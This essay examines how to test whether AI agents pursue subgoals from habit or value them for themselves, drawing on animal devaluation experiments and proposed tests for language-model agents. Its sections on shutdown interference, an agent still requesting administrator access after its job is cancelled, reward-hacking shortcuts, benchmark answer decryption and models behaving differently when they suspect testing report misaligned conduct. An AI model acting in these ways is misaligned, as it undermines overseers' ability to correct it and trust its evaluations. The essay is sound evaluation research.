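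Real networks are far more complicated, but they have the same basic problem. If an input never changes during training, making behaviour depend on it doesn't improve training performance. Shah and colleagues' shield collectors and Lampinen and colleagues' maze agents fit this explanation, since both did better after training in a wider range of situations, but neither experiment was designed to separate the effect of that range from the effect of the amount of training.

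To separate the effects of training length and goal variety, an experimenter has to decide whether to match agents on total episodes or on episodes per goal. An agent that splits 10,000 episodes evenly among 20 goals gets only 500 per goal, so it may stay flexible because it has practised each goal less. The experiment therefore needs another agent that trains for 10,000 episodes on each of the 20 goals, or 200,000 in total. If that agent stays flexible and an agent trained for 10,000 episodes on a single goal does not, variety is the better explanation.

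### Testing deep agents and language models during training

No published study seems to give an ordinary deep reinforcement learning agent or a language model the same devaluation test at successive points in its training. None seems to measure whether long fine-tuning or reinforcement learning makes a language model slower to drop a subgoal when its end goal changes. Arike and colleagues' agents drifted more after a longer profit phase, but that phase took place in the models' context, not in their training.

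The experiment would be easier with networks than with animals. The mice had to go back to training between tests, and each test could affect the next. With a network, the experimenter can save a copy, called a checkpoint, at each stage, test the copy, and let the original continue training undisturbed.

Each checkpoint needs two tests. In the first, the experimenter freezes the weights, changes the goal input or describes the change in the agent's context, and counts how often the agent still acts. In the second, the experimenter trains another copy under the new conditions and counts the updates it needs to change its behaviour. Suppose an early checkpoint and a late one both stop at once in the first test, but in the second the early one needs 50 updates and the late one needs 5,000. In that case, longer training has made the agent slower to relearn but not insensitive to its goal.

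Later checkpoints will usually also be better at the task, which can distort the comparison. De Wit and colleagues ran into this problem in their first experiment, where the people with more practice pressed more for the valued outcome as well as, to a lesser extent, for the devalued one. The mouse study used a measure that partly corrects for this:

devaluation index = presses when devalued ÷ (presses when devalued + presses when valued)

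An index of 0.5 means that devaluation made no difference, and 0 means that the animal stopped completely. An early checkpoint that presses 10 times when the outcome is valued and 5 times when it is devalued scores 0.33, the same as a later one that presses 100 and 50 times. A checkpoint that has barely learned to press can score close to 0.5 because it knows too little, so the experimenter should begin testing only once the agent performs the task reliably.

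The response-time results in people suggest testing each checkpoint of a language model both with and without room to reason before acting. If training on thousands of similar jobs has built a tendency to ask for administrator access, the model might still ask for it on a cancelled job when it has to act immediately, but not when it can reason first. If the gap between the two conditions grew from one checkpoint to the next, that would be evidence that the tendency was strengthening, even if the model passed every test in which it could reason.

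## Telling a habit from a subgoal pursued for its own sake

Suppose an agent keeps asking for administrator access after its owner cancels the job that needed it, and the tester has confirmed that the agent registered the cancellation. Asking may have become a habit, or training may have led the agent to value access for its own sake. A devaluation test can't separate these explanations, because it changes only the value of the end goal, and the agent's asking no longer depends on that value in either case.

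The explanations predict different behavior when the usual way of getting access stops working. A habit is tied to its usual trigger and actions, so an agent that fills in a request form out of habit will keep filling it in, or stop if the form disappears. An agent that values access should look for another way to get it, perhaps by asking a different employee or searching old files for a password.

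### A test with two factors

A tester can use this difference by separately varying whether the end goal is intact or cancelled and whether the usual route to the subgoal is open or blocked. For example, suppose an agent has learned to walk down a corridor to a key, unlock a door with it and collect the treasure behind it. The tester cancels the end goal by removing the treasure and showing the agent the empty room. The tester blocks the usual route by walling off the corridor, but the agent can still get the key by pressing a switch that opens a hatch. The table gives the expected behaviour, and its last row adds a condition in which picking up the key also hurts the agent.

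| Condition | Agent that serves the end goal | Habitual agent | Agent that values the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure present, corridor open | Collects the key | Collects the key | Collects the key |
| Treasure present, corridor blocked | Uses the switch | Walks to the wall or gives up | Uses the switch |
| Treasure gone, corridor open | Leaves the key | Collects the key | Collects the key |
| Treasure gone, corridor blocked | Leaves the key | Walks to the wall or gives up | Uses the switch |
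| Treasure gone, corridor open, key harmful | Leaves the key | Collects the key | Leaves the key |

An ordinary devaluation test removes the treasure but leaves the corridor open. The habitual agent and the agent that values the key behave the same way in this test. If the corridor is also blocked, only the agent that values the key uses the switch.

The other conditions are still necessary, because an agent might ignore the switch only because it can't work out how to use it. Suppose an agent collects the key in 98 of 100 runs when nothing has changed, in 90 when only the corridor is blocked, in 60 when only the treasure is gone, and in 5 when both have changed. The 90 pickups with the corridor blocked show that the agent can use the switch. It rarely does so when the treasure is also gone, so most of the 60 pickups look like habit. If the last figure were 55, the agent would seem to want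 the key for its own sake.

The tester should also count trips to the blocked corridor. An agent that goes there out of habit and an agent that no longer pursues the key will both end up without it, but only the first will keep walking into the wall.

Some agents may combine habit with goal-directed control. Dezfouli and Balleine propose in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (2013) that a goal-directed process selects habitual action chunks. If an agent works this way and values the key, it might start its old routine and reach the wall a few times before trying the switch, so each run has to be long enough for this to happen.

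### How new the new route has to be

The new route to the key should require a kind of action that never produced a key in training. A second corridor would probably not be enough, because an agent that trained in thousands of mazes, with the key in a different place each time, may have learned to move towards any key it sees. It would then take the second corridor even if it didn't value the key. The tester could first teach the agent to use a switch to open hatches that hold other objects, so that it knows how the switch works but has never used it to get a key.

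Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) provide some evidence in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* that knowledge of what to seek transfers better than knowledge of how to get it when an agent's actions change. They trained a network to produce rewards that would help new agents learn a family of tasks. For comparison, they trained policies that could be carried over directly to new tasks. Then they reversed the controls, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. The policies did poorly, but new agents that learned from the network's rewards did well. New agents trained this way also did well when they had four extra diagonal moves.

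However, the rewards helped only when used to train a new agent from scratch. An agent with frozen weights might value the key and still fail to reach it by a new route, because it can neither plan nor learn that route. The tester would have to let such an agent learn before taking its failure as a sign of habit.

### Rats that work for a cue after its food has become worthless

Animal researchers have run experiments similar to the condition in which the treasure is gone and the corridor is blocked. A cue that comes before food, such as a light, corresponds to the key. If an animal learns a new action just to produce the cue, psychologists call the cue a conditioned reinforcer.

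Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, tested whether a cue paired with food still reinforces behavior after the food loses its value. Rigoli describes the design in *On the origin of the reward function* (2025). Animals first saw a visual cue followed by sugar water. The experimenters then devalued the sugar water with lithium chloride. When the animals were later given a lever that produced the cue but no food, they pressed it. They had no habit of pressing for the cue, because they first got the lever after the devaluation. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself.

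Burke, Franz and colleagues found the same in 11 rats (*Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations*). One group developed an aversion to the pellets that had followed a cue, and a control group did not. The experimenters then removed the food cup and gave all the rats a lever and a chain. One produced the food cue for a second, and the other produced a control cue. The rats worked more for the food cue (p = 0.043), and devaluation made no significant difference. A sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect, but the 12 control rats in a follow-up experiment on brain damage also showed no effect of devaluation.

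The result depends on what the animal has learned about the cue. Burke and colleagues trained another cue to signal mainly which flavour of pellet was coming. They presented it alongside an older cue that already predicted an equally attractive pellet of a different flavour, so the rats had little to learn from the new cue except the flavour. Five rats worked as much for this cue as for an ordinary food cue. But in a related study by the same laboratory, devaluing the pellet abolished healthy rats' responding for a cue of this kind. Rats can therefore seek a cue either for itself or for the particular food it signals.

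Distance from the food may matter too. Rigoli describes an experiment in which animals learned that a light preceded food, and then that a tone preceded the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. This suggests that subgoals several steps from the end goal might be the most likely to keep their value after the end goal loses its own. But these were responses to the cues themselves, and Rigoli notes that nobody has tested whether animals would learn a new action to produce the tone.

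### A stored value or a lasting end

Learning a new action for a cue doesn't show that the cue will remain valuable forever. Rigoli suggests that the cue first acquires a cached value, which the animal then treats as a reward when it plans. An agent that only learns cached values could also pass the new-action test. Suppose holding the key has a cached value of 8 and standing by the switch has a value of 0. The first time the agent happens to press the switch and get the key, the prediction error is:

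reward + value of holding the key − value of standing by the switch = 0 + 8 − 0 = 8

The agent therefore becomes more likely to press the switch, even though the key now leads to nothing. Cached values are usually considered a mechanism of habit, but here they lead the agent to take a new action. The table's prediction for the habitual agent applies to a fixed response to a situation, not to every agent that learns cached values.

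Continued learning can distinguish a leftover cached value from a lasting one. If nothing of value follows the key and the learning rate is 0.1, the key's cached value falls from 8 to about 2.8 after ten pickups and to about 1 after twenty. An agent that is rewarded for the key itself has no such reason to stop picking it up. Rigoli reports that conditioned reinforcers lose their power when animals repeatedly experience them without food. It is still unclear whether they lose it completely or would regain it in another setting.

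### Making the subgoal itself unattractive

The tester can also devalue the key, as in the last row of the table. This separates a habit from a valued subgoal without requiring the agent to find a new route. The test works best once the treasure is gone, because an agent that values the key and an agent that serves the end goal might both accept some harm to reach the treasure while it is still there.

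*Reexposure to a Conditioned Reinforcer Following Outcome Elevation and Devaluation*, by Nerz, Bond and colleagues, describes a study in which Stahlman, Elliott and Leising paired a food cue with a mild foot shock. After one pairing, rats pressed for the cue about as much as control rats whose cue and shock came at separate times. They pressed less only if they experienced the cue again before the test, either alone or with a second shock.

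An artificial agent may also need to encounter the harmful key again before the test, away from its usual route. Otherwise it might keep collecting the key because it hasn't yet connected the harm with the key, and the tester would mistake this for a habit.

Nerz and colleagues tried a milder change in 24 rats. After the rats had learned to press for a cue, the experimenters paired the cue once with food that was better than, worse than or the same as before, and then presented the cue once more. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they pressed. One pairing may not have been enough, so a tester who devalues a subgoal should first confirm that the agent avoids it when given a free choice.

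### Why the difference matters

An agent that values a subgoal may abandon the end goal even when nobody has cancelled that goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. From there it can try to reach the subgoal, where the reward is −1. At the subgoal it can stay indefinitely or move on to the end goal, which has a large reward, M. After reaching the end goal, it returns to the common state.

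Let M be 100, and suppose each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1 per cent of the time. A full trip then takes 102 steps on average and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the agent's reward function mistakenly gives it 5 at the subgoal instead of −1. Under that function, a full trip earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the subgoal earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

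The mistake can be much smaller than this. Marklund and colleagues describe a reward function that confuses means with ends as a blend:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value of the state

The subgoal has a high value despite its penalty because it leads to the end goal. In this example, any β above about 0.02 keeps the agent at the subgoal. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed β, however small, the same happens if M is large enough and the common state is hard enough to leave.

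A habitual agent that had learned to make the full trip would keep getting a reward of 0.97 per step while the end goal was rewarded. If the end goal then became worthless, the agent would lose 1 per trip, or about 0.01 per step. An agent that stayed at the subgoal would lose about a hundred times as much.

Such a blend can arise when a system learns rewards from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, an assistant may wrongly infer that she likes the taste. Marklund and colleagues prove that a common method of learning rewards makes this mistake when people compare single steps and judge them by where they lead. The method then learns the value of each state instead of its reward.

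They also cite an agent that learned to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from rewards of this kind. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In a more worrying hypothetical case, a person wants an AI system to shut down, and the system earns reward for steps towards shutting down. It may then stay on to keep taking those steps.

In these cases, the agent can reach the end goal only rarely but can easily stay at the subgoal or repeat it. A key that the agent can pick up only once doesn't fit this pattern, so valuing it might cause only a detour. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about small mistakes covers only the three-state example, and they don't expect real learned rewards to match their formula exactly.

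### What researchers have run on artificial agents

No one seems to have published the full two-factor test on an artificial agent, or the condition that devalues the subgoal. Existing experiments cover parts of the test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, GPT-OSS-20B still collected a key in 17 per cent of runs after the researchers removed the door, but they left the end goal in place and the usual ways of reaching the key open. Menon and colleagues changed the end goal of trading agents without blocking any route. Zheng and colleagues changed the available actions but did not cancel the end goal. One of their tasks required a key, but they tested the new actions in a different task without one.

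Researchers could easily adapt the grid from the GPT-OSS-20B experiment by walling in the key and adding a switch that releases it. They would run this with and without a locked door, using the locked-door run to check that the model presses the switch when it needs the key. If the model stopped collecting the useless key when there was no door, the original 17 per cent would look more like a fixed response to keys within easy reach. If it went on pressing the switch about as often, that would be evidence that it valued the key. To complete the test, the researchers would also cancel the trip to the goal square.

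## Other explanations of a result, and the controls for them

A tester who removes the treasure and walls off the corridor can still misread the agent's behavior. The agent may collect a useless key without having a habit of collecting keys, or leave the key alone for a reason unrelated to the treasure. In *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, Watson, O’Callaghan and colleagues explain that the usual evidence for a habit is a null result, where the experimenter finds no difference between responding for valued and devalued outcomes. An animal can also produce a null result because it is confused, has not yet learned what the lever delivers, or is trying things out now that the food has stopped.

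A small experiment can also miss a real effect of devaluation. Suppose devaluation lowers the share of runs in which an agent takes an action from 70 to 50 per cent. An ordinary significance test would detect this drop only about a quarter of the time with 20 runs in each condition, but more than four-fifths of the time with 100 runs in each.

### Too little ability to adjust

CogEval's models often chose the wrong room before anything had changed, so their wrong answers afterwards were not evidence of habit. To interpret a failure, a tester needs to know how well the agent could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, offer a measure that takes ability into account:

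goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

An agent that does as well as its abilities allow scores 1, even if it performs the task badly, and an agent that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means the tester has underestimated the agent's abilities.

The researchers tested eight language models in a text world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but the readings varied by about 10 per cent of the block's height. To estimate the model's ability, the researchers separately asked it to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

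With four blocks, random pairs average 15 cm in height and the tallest pair is 17 cm. Suppose the simulated builder averages 16.8 cm and the model 16.2 cm. The model's goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67. The model falls 0.8 cm short of the tallest pair, with 0.2 cm due to its limited ability to measure and 0.6 cm due to not making full use of that ability.

Most models did not fully use their abilities, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers. Context length was not usually the main cause of the shortfall, because Gemini models generally did better than on the whole task when the researchers led them through the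 same subtasks one at a time in a single conversation.

A tester could adapt the formula to devaluation. Suppose an agent chooses the still-valued outcome in 60 per cent of runs after the change. Random choice would do so in 50 per cent, and a fresh copy that knows the new values from the start does so in 75 per cent. The agent's score is (60 − 50) ÷ (75 − 50) = 0.4. It would be 0.2 if the tester used 100 per cent as the benchmark instead of 75. If the fresh copy chose the still-valued outcome in only 52 per cent of runs, the score would mean very little, and the tester should find an easier task.

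The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained a model to keep its output short or finish quickly, which would discourage it from taking many measurements. A low score may therefore reflect a competing goal.

In their experiments, weaker models also sometimes got stuck in a loop, measuring the same block again and again because their recent output consisted of the same command. This fault could easily be mistaken for habit. To test whether a loop explains an agent's persistence, a tester can start the agent at the same choice with a short history that contains no string of identical actions.

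### News that the agent has not taken in

Some of the rats in Balleine and colleagues' experiments kept performing the first action in a chain until they had tasted the sucrose again. Menon and colleagues' trading agents may have kept their old goal because nobody told them that the system prompt had changed. In both cases, the behaviour looks like habit but could come from missing information. (A frozen network that sees only its current state is the extreme case, because the news never reaches it.)

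To check that devaluation has worked in animals, experimenters usually offer the devalued food freely and see whether the animals refuse it. With a language model, the tester can copy the run just before the choice and ask the copy what the outcome is now worth. The original run continues without the question, which might otherwise remind the model of the new value.

A correct answer to a direct question shows only that the model has the information, and the model may still not use it when it acts. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that a model often took a harmful action even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the action would harm real people. A better check is to give the copy a different decision that depends on the same news. If a client has closed an account, for example, the tester could ask the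 copy to choose which clients should receive next month's invoice. If the copy leaves out this client but keeps writing the client's report, it has evidently registered the closure and can use it.

### Instructions with more than one reading

Researchers have observed language models interfering with their own shutdown in the middle of a task, and some people first took this as a sign of self-preservation. But the models had received conflicting instructions to finish the task and to allow the shutdown. When other researchers made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared in their tests. It also disappeared when the shutdown came after the task was finished, as one would expect if staying on was a subgoal of finishing the task.

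There have been two main replies. One is that other attempts to clarify the instructions reduced the interference but did not eliminate it. The other is that obedience to a clear instruction shows only that the instruction outweighed the model's reason for staying on. The model may still work out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task, and may act on this when no instruction covers the situation. On this view, a drive to stay on is dangerous even as a subgoal, because staying on helps with almost any task. Supporters of the simpler explanation answer that a goal that comes from the prompt is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task.

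This disagreement is mostly about how dangerous a subgoal is. Neither reply gives much support to the original idea that the models valued survival for its own sake, though the clarified tests don't rule it out.

A tester can check for ambiguity by reporting results for several wordings of the same instruction. If an agent persists in 60 per cent of runs with one wording and almost never with four others, the wording is the likely cause. Removing the conflict, as the researchers did by moving the shutdown to the end, is a stronger check because it doesn't depend on finding the right wording.

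### Planning that ignores the devaluation

An agent that plans with a model can still choose an outcome it knows has lost its value if it sorts its experiences into separate situations, each with its own rules. A rat that became ill in its home cage may treat the pellets there as bad but still expect good pellets in the lever box, where it has eaten hundreds of them.

Suppose a pellet is worth 1 if it is still good and 0 if it is not, and the effort of pressing costs 0.1. Let p be the probability, in the planner's estimate, that the devaluation applies in the lever box. Pressing is then worth:

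(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 − 0.1 = 0.9 − p

If p is 0.6, pressing is still worth 0.3, so the planner presses. It stops only when p exceeds 0.9. The calculation uses no cached value or habit.

Long training can strengthen this effect, because each good pellet in the lever box is more evidence that the box has its own stable rules. In simulations, planners of this kind became insensitive to devaluation after overtraining but still rejected the devalued food in a separate consumption test. That test is the usual check that the devaluation worked, and it would not identify these agents as planners.

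These simulations show that a planner could behave like an overtrained rat, but not that rats work this way. Using two-step games, Gillan and colleagues found that people who plan more tend to be more sensitive to devaluation. The better planners in their second experiment did not seem to have formed a weaker preference for the action that led to the devalued coin, which could otherwise have explained the result. Participants chose that action on about 72 per cent of trials late in training, and this share had no significant correlation with model-based learning (0.11). However, the devaluation happened within the same game, so participants had little reason to think that it applied elsewhere.

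Testers can control for this by delivering the news in the test setting, as some rat experimenters do. For a language-model agent, the tester can put the news in the same conversation as the task and state which task it concerns, then compare this agent with one that reads the news in notes from another project. If only the second agent persists, it may be treating the news as irrelevant to the current task.

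### Learning during the test

An agent that learns from what happens during the test can also look goal-directed when it isn't. A true extinction test is meant to prevent this, but it is very hard to arrange for a language-model agent. Freezing the weights doesn't help, because everything a tool returns enters the context, which the model reads before acting again.

If the agent seeking administrator access for a web service that has since shut down stops after four requests, it may be responding to the replies and not to the shutdown. A refusal gives it a reason to stop, and approval removes the need to ask again. An error message or several empty replies in a row suggest that the request system is broken.

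The cleanest solution is to score only the first action after the news. The tester saves the context at that point and runs 100 copies for one step each, then does the same for a control agent that was told about a different service. If 35 copies of the first agent and 90 of the second ask for access, feedback can't explain the difference, because no copy has received any yet.

This would miss an agent that pauses and then returns to the subgoal. The tester can add a longer test in which every request gets the same neutral reply in both conditions, such as a notice that the request is queued. The agent's own actions will still accumulate in its context, and Arike and colleagues found that models partly continue such patterns.

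The length of the test can also affect the result. Watson and colleagues warn that the difference between valued and devalued responding is often largest early in extinction and shrinks as all responding declines. A tester should therefore report responding throughout the test.

### Familiar tasks

Many psychology papers describe the two-step task and the devaluation experiment, along with the behaviour expected from a planner. A language model may have been trained on these papers and could give the planner's answer from memory without planning, just as Akam and colleagues' agents could give it without predicting where their actions led.

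Models can also find answers during a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a web-search benchmark leak onto the public web through papers, blog posts and discussions of code. A model can come across these answers while searching. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answers. An agent with web access could similarly look up a published revaluation task.

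Changing the story helps only if the model doesn't recognize the underlying structure. A better control is to include versions where the familiar answer is wrong. In the six-state test, the agent should always switch to the other starting state after the change. A tester could add a version that lowers the reward in state 5 from 10 to 6 and leaves the reward in state 6 at 1, so that state 1 remains the better start. A model that has learned only to switch after a change would fail this version.

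### Recognizing that it is a test

Language models now often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that suspects a test could stop pursuing a devalued outcome because it guesses that the testers want it to stop. It would pass, but might behave differently if it learned of the same devaluation during ordinary work.

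A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to estimate how often awareness of a test influenced a concrete choice. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the estimate was 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

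To measure the effect, a tester has to change what the model believes about the test. In another blog post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempted models to cheat by taking a shortcut. Adding one line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's went from 57 to 53 per cent. The author calls the work tentative, and the result comes from a single environment, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is very large.

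*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that telling an agent it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted its performance substantially. The shift went in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was wrong. This may be compatible with peralice's finding, because peralice's line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

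A model that recognizes a test may look worse rather than better. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong objective. In a cancellation test, a model might treat the cancellation as a trick and carry on with the job, which a tester could mistake for habit.

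A tester can run the devalued and control conditions with several statements of purpose, such as that the test measures accuracy, speed or response to new information. If the agent stops only when the statement hints that stopping is correct, the result depends on what it infers the tester wants. If it stops regardless of the stated purpose, the outcome's value is a better explanation. Building the test from ordinary jobs that users actually cancel also helps, as does comparing the results with how agents behave in real use.

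### Averages that hide individual runs

A group can look goal-directed even when most of its members are not. Watson and colleagues describe a human devaluation experiment in which about a third of the participants responded more for the valued food, while the rest responded about equally for both foods. The average difference was still significant, so a standard analysis would have classified the whole group as goal-directed.

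The same could happen with runs of one language model. Suppose an agent normally makes eight requests for access. After the cancellation, it makes none in 10 of 30 runs and eight in the other 20. The average falls to about 5.3, so the agent appears somewhat less persistent, although no single run showed a partial drop.

Behaviour can also vary within one run. Watson and colleagues cite work in which mice pressed the same kind of lever for the same food either habitually or in a goal-directed way, depending on the context. They also discuss the possibility that an animal switches rapidly between the two during a test, in which case a total count would mix both. The order of an agent's actions can therefore be informative, since eight requests straight after the news might have a different cause from eight spread over a long run.

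### Whether the two tests measure one thing

Most habit research relies on devaluation alone, as Watson and colleagues point out, although a habit is supposed to persist under both devaluation and contingency tests. This is a problem because the two tests can disagree. Halbout and colleagues' rats worked less for a food they had just eaten their fill of, but did not adjust when that food began to arrive free. In overtrained mice, the tests did agree, since inhibiting one brain region restored sensitivity to both devaluation and omission, a contingency test.

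The two tests require different abilities, so we should expect their results to disagree sometimes. An agent may be good at using new information about an outcome to adjust an old action but slow to learn from experience that the action no longer affects the outcome, or the reverse.

| After devaluation | After contingency degradation | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | Stops | Goal-directed action, or a model that has guessed what the tester wants |
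| Stops | Persists | Slow learning about the free outcomes, or another purpose for the action |
| Persists | Stops | Cached values that changed with new experience, or news of the devaluation that did not get through |
| Persists | Persists | A habit built by repetition, an action valued for its own sake, or failure to take in either change |

It seems best to report the two test results separately. A single score for goal-directedness would hide disagreements between them, which are often the most useful clue to what the agent is doing. When an agent keeps performing the action in both tests, a tester still needs the two-factor test to tell a habit from a valued subgoal.

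### A checklist for testers

1. Confirm that the agent has learned the original task, and that a fresh copy can do the new one when it knows about the change from the start.
2. Confirm that the agent has taken in the news and can use it in another decision. Do this on a copy so that the check doesn't remind the agent under test.
3. Include an alternative that is still worth pursuing, so that a general slowdown doesn't pass for a response to the change.
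4. Withhold feedback by scoring the first action after the news. In longer tests, give the same neutral replies in the devalued and control conditions.
5. Vary the wording of the instructions, the story and the stated purpose of the test, and include versions in which the familiar answer is wrong.
6. Report what happened in each run, with the order of actions, as well as the average.
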